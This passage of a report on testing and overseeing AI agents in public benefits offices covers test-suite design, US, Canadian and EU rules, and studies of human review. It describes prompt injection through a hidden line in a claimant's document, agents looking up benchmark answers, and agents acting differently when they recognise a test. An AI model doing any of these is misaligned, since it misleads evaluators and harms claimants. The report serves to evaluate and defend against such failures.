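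Attackers cause a different problem because they choose their cases. A claimant could upload a tenancy agreement with a hidden line telling the agent to mark the claim as verified, which is called prompt injection. A weakness that appears in one ordinary letter in a million may never show up in testing, but an attacker who finds it can use it in every letter. Rabanser and colleagues did not test attacks, so their robustness scores cover only accidents. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* adds that such weaknesses can be unfair, since people who know how to exploit them get an advantage over honest claimants.

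Agents may also look up a test's answers instead of working them out. The Princeton team found many cases in which agents answering GAIA questions went straight to a website that hosted the answers, which were also in a file the agents could open. Kirgis describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the test's data in a web search and looked up the solution. A score earned this way is no evidence of how the agent would handle a case with no published answer.

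An agent might also behave differently if it recognises a test. In the Princeton tests, some folder names revealed the benchmark's name until the team removed it. The tracker does not report that any agent became more careful as a result. If one did, more trials would not help, because even 30,000 trials without a failure would bound only its failure rate in tests, not in real work. The best protection is to make the test as much like real work as possible, with real case files, ordinary folder names and a full copy of the records system.

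Faults in a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. Agents in the Princeton tests failed every task that involved an Excel file because a software component was missing. If the answer key is wrong for one case in 1,000, even a perfect agent will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 trials. An office needs to check the answer key before it blames the agent for a rare failure.

### A test suite for a benefits agent

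No existing benchmark covers benefits, so an office will probably have to build its own. A national office that wants to let an agent change and suspend payments might start with these sets of cases. The sizes are suggestions, based on the rule of three where it applies.

| Cases | What they reveal | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Random past cases where the payment should continue | Wrongful suspensions | 30,000 |
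| Past cases where the payment should stop or change | Missed changes and wrong amounts | 3,000 |
| Extra cases from each group at particular risk | Errors that fall on one group | 3,000 a group |
| Ordinary cases, each reworded five ways and run five times | Sensitivity to wording, inconsistency | 500 |
| Cases with missing records or a failing database | Whether the agent stops or guesses | 500 |
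| Documents with hidden instructions or forged details | Weakness to attack | As many as specialists can devise |

Even the largest set takes less work to score than its size suggests. Once the office knows that a payment should continue, software can count any suspension as a failure, so nobody has to read 30,000 results. Establishing that each payment should continue takes more work. The office can't safely treat old decisions as correct answers, because doing so with MiDAS's findings would have rewarded false accusations. Two experienced caseworkers could judge each doubtful case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The suite also needs cases where payments should stop, because an agent that never stopped a payment would pass this set perfectly.

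The test cases for groups at risk should include some where a neutral-looking rule does harm, like the unemployment limit in Rystrøm and colleagues that may catch women on maternity leave. An agent could adopt a similar rule even if no official wrote it. Testers could give it pairs of claimants whose records differ only in the reason for a gap in employment, and check whether it treats each claimant as the law requires. If the agent handled 3,000 cases from a group without a failure, the office could bound the failure rate in that group at about one in 1,000. Matching the tighter overall bound would take 30,000 such cases from every group.

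The test suite should also record the steps the agent took in each case, because an agent that reaches the right amount but opens an unrelated person's medical file along the way has still failed. The office should check whether an official could explain the decision from the agent's log two years later. It should also measure how much each correct result costs, since *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* warns that running costs can differ between agents by orders of magnitude.

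Caseworkers know which claims are difficult, so they should help design the tests, as *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* recommends. Its interviews with six German officials found that staff already had heavy workloads and saw extra duties, including developing ways to evaluate models, as a burden. An office that wants a good test suite will have to take some of its best caseworkers off claims for several months. It should also keep the test cases secret from the supplier, run the tests without internet access, and add to the suite every serious error it later finds in use.

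## What do the rules require before a high-risk use begins?

An office that builds such a test suite may be doing more than the rules require. US federal agencies must test some AI uses before deploying them, but no general rule sets the number of test cases or an acceptable error rate. The rules mostly concern which uses need safeguards, and the agency that wants the tool usually decides that itself.

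The main US rule is M-25-21, a memorandum that OMB director Russell Vought issued in April 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and kept many of its safeguards. It binds only federal agencies and doesn't cover state bodies like Michigan's unemployment agency. It also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant probably can't win in court just by showing that an agency skipped a required test.

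### What counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact under M-25-21 when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
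- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

A use is high-impact only if it meets both parts of the definition. Software that assigns meeting rooms doesn't qualify, even if its output is the entire basis for the decisions, because nobody's rights depend on them. A summary that an official reads before refusing a housing grant concerns a serious decision, so whether it qualifies depends on how much the official relied on it. Vought states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

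The memorandum also lists 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The one most relevant to a benefits office covers applications for critical services and benefits, decisions on whether someone remains eligible, fraud detection, and penalties. Others cover emergency services, patient diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, federal hiring, and translation that directly informs an official decision. An agency can overcome the presumption if an official explains in writing to its chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition. That officer is responsible for both promoting AI within the agency and overseeing its risks.

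M-25-21 does not treat a system as AI if people wrote all the rules it follows, so it would not have covered some of the most harmful software in the earlier cases. A federal system that divided annual income by 26, as Robodebt did, would not need any of the safeguards below, but an agent doing the same job would need all of them, even if it made fewer mistakes.

### The seven practices

For each high-impact use, an agency must do the following:

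1. Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects the results expected in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks. An agency without access to the model can put questions to it and study the answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment, also before deployment. It compares the expected benefit with the existing process, and covers data quality, costs, effects on privacy and civil rights, and dates for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
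3. Monitor the AI in use for poor performance and harm, including harm that comes from later changes to the system or its surroundings.
4. Train the staff who operate it, and assess them.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, and where practicable a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. Give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and use it.

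For the agent that handles changes of address, the second item may be the most useful. Someone must sign a statement that the risk of wrongly suspending payments is acceptable, and they must have the independent reviewer's comments when they sign. None of the three governments that automated debt or fraud decisions in the 2010s seems to have had such a statement on file, signed by someone who had seen the doubts.

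The list is less specific about how much of each practice is enough. A test with 20 cases and one with 30,000 could both satisfy the first item, although the smaller test could not rule out a failure rate of one in ten. Phrases like "where feasible" also qualify four of the seven practices, including appeals. Some of this flexibility is justified. Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act immediately, where waiting for a person's approval would defeat its purpose. But an agency in a hurry can also use these phrases to justify doing very little.

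### Stopping, pilots and waivers

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. If a high-impact use did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it. The word "safely" matters for essential operations because immediately switching off a tool that sorts emergency calls may be more dangerous than running it for another week while staff prepare to take over.

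A pilot is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must be limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must track that certification centrally. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out, when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. And the agency must still apply the seven practices where practicable.

M-25-21 gives no figure for "limited". Suppose a benefits office with a million cases a year pilots an agent on 1% of them. If the agent wrongly stops payments in 0.5% of those cases, 50 people lose their income in a pilot that most officials would call small. An office can avoid this by having the agent process copies of real cases while staff make the decisions, but the exemption does not require this.

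A waiver excuses a high-impact use from one or more of the practices. Within an agency, only the chief AI officer can grant one. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that specific system, that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary.

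Deciding that a use is not high-impact takes less work than obtaining a waiver and removes more duties. The agency must give its chief AI officer a written explanation and publish a summary, but it needs no annual certificate, and none of the seven practices then applies. Under the main text of M-25-21, agencies send these determinations to OMB only on request, although a table at the end suggests that they report them regularly. An agency that finds the safeguards a burden therefore has a reason to reclassify a use rather than seek a waiver.

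### Is the memorandum still in force?

OMB does not appear to have amended M-25-21, and the government's personnel office still treated it as controlling in August 2026. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds separate duties for buying large language models. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules so that contracts require compliance with those principles, and to give staff a way to report outputs that violate them.

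The order of 29 September 2026 that told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" changes almost nothing about these requirements. Agencies need not revise earlier documents, and for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). A use classed as high-impact AI before the order is now high-impact SI, with the same seven practices. Anyone tracing a system through public records will have to search under both names, especially as some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

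A later change to legal definitions could matter more. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence, which only Congress can enact. A narrower definition could remove some systems from laws that rely on the current one. It would not automatically alter M-25-21, which takes its definition of AI from a 2019 defence act, not from the provision the order cites. But the proposal must also suggest matching changes to other statutes.

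### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives the best account of which agencies complied. Its reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with the inventories published by then.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
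| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
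| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels; said it had not had to end any use |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had published no update and did not reply to FedScoop |

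The VA's result is the most encouraging. Its high-impact uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and the four withdrawals suggest that the deadline led staff to check whether each system was ready. But a completed form is weak evidence of a good test. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, while its own inventory showed that two of those guardrails were incomplete.

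The departments without an update include some with the most power over individuals, such as Homeland Security, whose officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their faces against a database. The department may have done all the required work without publishing it, and a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected the shutdown as an excuse because agencies had a year's warning. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that they had two years' warning, because the Biden administration had set similar requirements in March 2024. M-25-21 sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

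Hardly any agency used a waiver. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The waiver excused the tool from independent review, but the inventory lists the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Someone at the laboratory may have been extra careful or misunderstood the form. These inventories contain errors, so a single entry is weak evidence.

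### Hiring tools and the "principal basis" test

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal civil service, issued a memo with the first detailed official interpretation of the phrase "principal basis". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) concludes that most common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. These include drafting job announcements, helping to evaluate applicants, checking files before an offer, and analysing completed hiring.

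Kupor asks what actually justifies the decision in the documented workflow. If an official reads the applicant's own papers, weighs them against the criteria and bases the recorded conclusion on them, the AI's summary was only an aid. If the official merely approves the summary or copies its reasons into the file, the AI supplied the justification and the use is high-impact, regardless of the written procedure. The same test applies when an AI ranks candidates, so an official must be able to trace each score to the agreed scoring plan and the candidate's answers. That could be difficult with a language model, which can write a plausible reason for a score without having used that reason to produce it.

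This test makes it hard for an agency to save much time while avoiding the safeguards. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each file properly, or about 67 hours in total. If the official instead uses AI summaries and spends one minute on each applicant, the work takes less than seven hours, but it would be hard to argue that the official had independently reviewed every file. An agency could settle many such arguments by publishing the average time its staff spend on each case.

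OPM's case for the memo is that too much caution also does harm. In *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, writes that an employee who tries a new tool risks being blamed for any misuse while others benefit from the faster process, so many people do nothing. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and applicants take other jobs while they wait. Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026) reports that Gabe Menchaca, an OMB official under President Biden, also expects the guidance to help, because agencies have learned to wait until OPM tells them that something is allowed.

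Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to how the memo treats applicant evaluation. He told FedScoop in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that an AI summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job, yet the agency may still not have to test the tool for errors or bias. An official who reads every file after seeing the AI's ranking may read the highest- and lowest-ranked files differently. Kupor recommends checking accuracy by sampling, particularly where an applicant would be removed from consideration, and reminds agencies that the high-impact label does not forbid a use. If so, applying the label to a tool that ranks people would require some testing and paperwork, which seems reasonable.

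### Accurate sorting or avoidance?

The April reclassifications may have been honest corrections or a way around the deadline. Three uses are too few to prove either, but they are worth examining because an agency introducing an agent will have the same choice about how to classify it.

Energy's two uses were Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant built into office software, and Copilot Studio, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For the first, sorting is the more convincing explanation. Staff mostly use such an assistant to draft and summarise, and it is rarely the principal basis for anything that affects the public. The high-impact label had few consequences before the deadline, so a cautious official might have applied it freely and reconsidered only when it began to require work. Copilot Studio is a harder case because staff can use it to build their own agents. One agent might answer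 questions about parking and another screen job applicants, so a single label for Copilot Studio is a poor guide to the risk of either.

The use EPA reclassified was a records management system. The new label is probably right if the system only files documents, but that is less clear if it also decides which records to delete or which ones match a citizen's request.

The timing and direction of the changes both support the suspicion of avoidance. The relabelled uses that FedScoop describes all moved out of the high-impact category, and officials who were correcting mistakes would probably have moved some into it too. However, the VA kept the label on 90 deployed uses and did the paperwork, which is evidence against widespread evasion at the deadline.

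Uses that never had the label may be a larger problem. Anex-Ries observes that agencies often conclude that a tool is not high-impact because it does not make the decision directly, which is a looser standard than Kupor's. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, although it backs loans and access to loans is one of the categories presumed to be high-impact. There may be a good explanation, but the agency should give it. About 3,170 of the 3,611 uses in the federal inventory lack the label. An outside reviewer could classify a random sample of 100 of these again. If five were high-impact, that would suggest roughly 160 such uses across government without the required safeguards.

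The high-impact label also affects what the public can see. OMB lets agencies report common commercial products collectively, but they must list any high-impact use separately. If an agency reclassifies its use of such a product as not high-impact, that use can lose its separate inventory entry as well as its safeguards.

### How Canada and the European Union draw the line

Canada sorts systems into four levels instead of using a single threshold. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. It covers fixed rules as well as AI, so a Canadian system like Robodebt would have needed an assessment. Before using a system, the department must complete a public questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which determines the system's level.

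| Level | Typical effect on people | Who may make the decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system alone |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system alone |
| III | High; lasting and difficult to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high; permanent and irreversible | A person must make the final decision |

Other duties rise with the level. Outside experts must review the system from level II upwards, people whose requests are refused must get a fuller explanation, and a level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval to operate. The scale suits a benefits office better than the American definition does, because it is based directly on how long the harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it. Correcting an address would fall at the bottom of the scale, and suspending the rent money of someone close to eviction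 would fall near the top.

The scoring should give some credit for good safeguards, but it lets a department drop the most important one, a person making the final decision, by describing the others well. The questionnaire turns the answers on risk into a percentage, and level III starts just above 50%. A department that also scores at least 80% on the questions about safeguards gets a 15% reduction. A system with a raw score of 55% can then drop to level II, where the rules no longer require a person to make the final decision.

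The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, is a law rather than a government's instruction to its own departments. Its list of high-risk purposes includes deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits; sorting emergency calls; and running the safety components of water and electricity supplies. Before releasing a high-risk system, the supplier must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. This goes further than the American memorandum, although the supplier chooses the thresholds. A public authority must then assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. It must also assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, register the use in an EU database and tell the people affected.

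Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The EU's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as benefits. Systems for public authorities that are on the market before the duties begin have until August 2030 to comply. A European benefits office could therefore run an agent for several years before it has to meet the full requirements. US federal agencies have had to meet their own, looser requirements since April 2026.

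The EU also allows an exception similar to the "principal basis" test. A system with a listed purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares a case for someone to assess. The exception does not apply if the system profiles individuals, so the Dutch tax authority probably could not have relied on it for a model that scored parents.

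### Why agents are hard to classify

All three sets of rules set duties mainly by a system's purpose or its role in a decision. This works for a tool that produces one score for one official, but it works less well for an agent that takes many different actions.

Some agents are still easy to classify. M-25-21 refers to "decisions or actions", so an agent that suspends a payment on its own is the principal basis for an action that affects someone's income. Part of America.gov, the government's new conversational portal, also seems easy to classify. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the portal should handle passport renewals and Medicare enrolment by the end of 2026, and the ability to apply for critical federal benefits is on the list of presumed categories.

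The rules are hard to apply to agents that never decide anything important. For example, an agent might only manage a benefits office's incoming mail. For each message it identifies the sender, attaches the documents, merges duplicates, requests anything missing, sets a priority and chooses a team. If each of these six steps went wrong once in 1,000 messages, and each mistake delayed a payment by two weeks, about 6,000 people would wait for every million messages a year. At $1,500 a month, the office would pay roughly $4.2 million late. Yet no official could point to a decision for which the agent was the principal basis, because a caseworker would make every entitlement decision later.

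The IRS agents described earlier may be of this kind. ExecutiveGov reports their supplier's assurance that they make no final decisions, which is almost exactly what an agency would write to explain why a use is not high-impact. That assurance could be accurate even if the agents left thousands of taxpayers waiting.

Vought was aware of the general problem, since a later part of M-25-21 describes risks that arise when AI "performs a background task or silently declines to take an action", or when it only informs a decision. But this passage explains how to think about risk, and the definition that triggers the seven practices does not repeat it. Chief AI officers may revisit any classification at any time, so a careful one could use the passage to treat the mail agent as high-impact, but one under pressure to increase adoption could choose not to.

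A correct label can also go out of date when an assistant gains new permissions and becomes an agent. M-25-21 requires reassessment after a significant change, but only as part of the impact assessment, and a use without the label never had one. OPM's template for hiring tools is better because it requires the agency to revisit its decision whenever the tool, the workflow or its context changes materially. Agencies could apply this rule to every agent and count any new permission as a material change.

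EU law partly addresses the same problem. An authority that uses a general office assistant for benefits decisions takes on the supplier's legal duties, including testing and technical documentation. That should make a benefits office more cautious about building its own agent from a kit. The rule does not help with the mail agent, which could count as a preparatory tool under EU law too.

As an alternative, the FedScoop commentary *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* proposes classifying an agent by its authority, meaning the records it can change and the messages it can send without approval. An office can read an agent's permissions from its settings, whereas the "principal basis" test depends on what staff actually do, particularly whether their review is more than a formality.

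M-25-21 excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, so no version of the test applies to it. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the seven practices. The Department of Defense is not exempt for its ordinary systems, such as those for payroll, but outsiders have little means of checking its compliance because it is not in the inventory. Separate policies govern the excluded systems. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the president directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The EU's law also excludes military and national security uses, so in both the US and the EU the general rules do not cover some of the agents that could do the most physical harm.

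## Can human review and appeals catch an agent's errors?

M-25-21 requires suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal, but it sets no minimum for how many errors either must catch. Human reviewers catch some of an agent's mistakes but miss many, especially when the mistake looks plausible, the screen shows too little information or the queue is long. An office will usually get more from its reviewers by having them check only the few actions that could do serious harm and a random sample of the rest.

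### Three points at which a person can step in

Approval before each action (a "human in the loop") means that a person must agree before the action takes effect. If the change-of-address agent proposes suspending a payment, the request waits until a caseworker accepts or rejects it. This is the only form of review that can stop a single irreversible act, such as sending a medical file to a stranger. But the caseworker sees only what the agent proposes, so if the agent overlooks an email about a new baby and proposes nothing, the caseworker has no request to review.

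In live supervision, also called "human on the loop", a person watches the agent and can stop it but does not approve each action. An agent that takes 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day takes one about every three seconds, so nobody can read them all. A supervisor can still notice a pattern, such as 40 suspensions in ten minutes when there are usually two. If she needs two minutes to notice the pattern and stop the agent, it will have taken about 40 more actions.

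Live supervision also counts inaction as approval, so a supervisor who looks away for a minute approves everything the agent does in that minute. The same was true in an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), where people watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, using websites. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and only skipping counted as disagreement.

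Auditing a sample of the agent's completed work cannot prevent the errors it finds, but it can prevent repeats if someone fixes the cause. It can also find things the agent should have done but did not, as long as the office samples whole cases and not just actions. The auditor has to know the right answer, which can be difficult. For example, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that nobody can identify a biased decision without knowing what an unbiased one would have been.

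| Form of review | What it can prevent | What it can only discover, or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A wrong act that the request makes visible | Acts the agent never proposed; harm that depends on earlier steps |
| Live supervision | The later part of a long or repeated fault | The first wrong acts, and anything over in seconds |
| Audit of a sample | Repeats of an error, once someone fixes the cause | Discovers errors in the sample; misses those outside it |

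People who work with agents every day tend to combine several kinds of oversight. The 17 experienced software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) watched agents live and reviewed the results afterwards. They also set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent, which can prevent errors.

### The arithmetic of review

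Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs three minutes to check each one. Checking a day's actions takes 500 hours, which is a full day's work for about 63 reviewers. If 2% of the actions are wrong, there are 200 errors a day. Reviewers who catch 60% of them stop 120 and let 80 through, or 20,000 in a year of 250 working days.

Auditing 5% of the actions takes only 25 hours of work a day, or about three people. The sample of 500 will contain about ten errors, and the auditors will catch about six. If the agent's error rate doubled overnight, they would catch about 12, and the office would probably notice within a few days. But if the agent wrongly stops a woman's payment, the audit has only a 3% chance of catching the error. The audit is also slow to find rare faults. A fault that harmed one person a day would continue for an average of about 33 working days before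 an auditor caught an instance of it, and even then the auditor might take it for a one-off.

These sums leave out the correct actions that reviewers block. If reviewers reject one in ten of the 9,800 correct actions, 980 people a day wait for something they should have received at once.

Reviewing only the serious actions leaves more time for each one. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 actions stop or reduce a payment. Two reviewers could check them all at three minutes each. Ten reviewers could spend 16 minutes on each, long enough to read the tenancy agreement and perhaps ring the claimant.

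*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for this kind of rationing. It predicts that a reviewer who receives 500 requests a day, rather than five, will be approving out of habit by about the 300th. Deciding which actions to send is difficult. When people labelled 125 agent actions by risk, their agreement scored only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An office can avoid much of this disagreement by choosing types of action in advance, for example by sending every suspension to a person, however risky the particular case seems.

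The choice of agent also affects how many reviewers are needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%, perhaps because the second was better at identifying its own doubtful cases. At 10,000 actions a day, the first would need 960 more reviews a day, or six more full-time staff. A benefits office would want far more than 76% reliability, but it could run the same comparison before buying an agent.

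### Do people simply follow a machine's advice?

Missed errors are usually attributed to automation bias, but experiments on it have produced mixed results. In an early test, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert. In a second study, people were readier to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source. A later test with Dutch civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal, found neither greater deference to the algorithm nor this bias against minority teachers, perhaps because the scandal had made officials wary.

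In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch police officers advice from a mock system for predicting crime. These officers were also selective, trusting and following the advice that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the advice made no difference. Officers with good judgement may therefore correct a faulty system, but prejudice may also lead officers to ignore a fair one.

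The largest of these experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reported on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. A third decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

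The warning did not help much. The professionals were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. Without AI advice, they had favoured women, but with the biased AI they discriminated against them. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The professionals also often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Only a few euros were at stake, and real recruiters might take more care.

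A study of recruiters is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored how evenly a recruiting system treated men and women, with higher scores meaning fairer treatment. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, while the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched by hand without recommendations scored 0.813, and those who looked at the recommendations before searching by hand scored highest.

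Reviewers in all these studies used their own judgement, which sometimes improved decisions and sometimes made them worse. An office therefore can't use the accuracy of an agent or a caseworker alone to predict how well they will perform together, and has to test them as a pair. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study had asked for similar feedback, because at work they rarely learned whether a decision had been right.

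### What people miss when they supervise agents

An agent's supervisor may have to judge the last step of a long task, which can look harmless alone, while a person who reviews advice has only one recommendation to judge. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a report, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is right and the file name is ordinary.

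The researchers tested how much the approval screen matters. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, who each used one of four screens to approve or deny 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
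| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to rule out that it made no difference. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. At the same rates, reviewers checking the 10,000 daily actions would let through about 48 errors and block nearly 1,400 correct actions. Reviewers in an office would probably miss more errors and block fewer correct actions, because people who see one error in 50 requests are likely to be less suspicious than volunteers who see one in two.

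People find it hardest to catch errors in work that looks finished. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily spotted the fault when it made an automatic check fail. When the faulty code passed the checks, they found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the misses with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence that the work was correct at four or five out of five, so an office can't rely on reviewers to feel unsure when they have missed an error.

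Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, but the gap suggests that a three-minute limit could lower the catch rate. Advanced programmers dealt with 57% of the hidden faults and beginners with 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For a benefits office, this is a reason to choose reviewers who know benefits law over those who are keen on AI.

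Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. These counts are also small. If the effect is real, a warning at the start of a shift won't do much to help reviewers catch errors later in the shift.

Better displays may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. Their redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident than before that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A caseworker could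 make the same mistake with an agent that opened all the right documents but misread one of them.

Outside the laboratory, some people stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval works. An office can prevent staff from turning on automatic approval, but they will still be tempted to approve prompts without reading them.

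### Can a duty to review make a bad tool look safe?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021, revised 2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and make faulty tools look legitimate. An agency that doubts whether an agent is accurate enough to stop payments can deploy it anyway by having a caseworker click to approve its decisions. When something goes wrong, front-line staff may take the blame while the agency and its supplier avoid it.

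Michigan's experience with MiDAS fits this argument, since a staff member's name on a file did not show that anyone had thought about the case. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a related error, the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers respond to worries about an algorithm by adding a person to it. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Pairing a person with a machine does not necessarily combine their strengths, especially if the person has only a minute for each case.

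Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The justification would then need democratic public review and approval.

Oversight does sometimes succeed. Green himself notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a risk-scoring tool. A commentary in The Parliament Magazine cites drivers who have taken over from autonomous cars in time. The commentary accepts that oversight often fails, and an experiment by the same team found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with explanations and several rounds of practice. It concludes that the law should require tests of human oversight.

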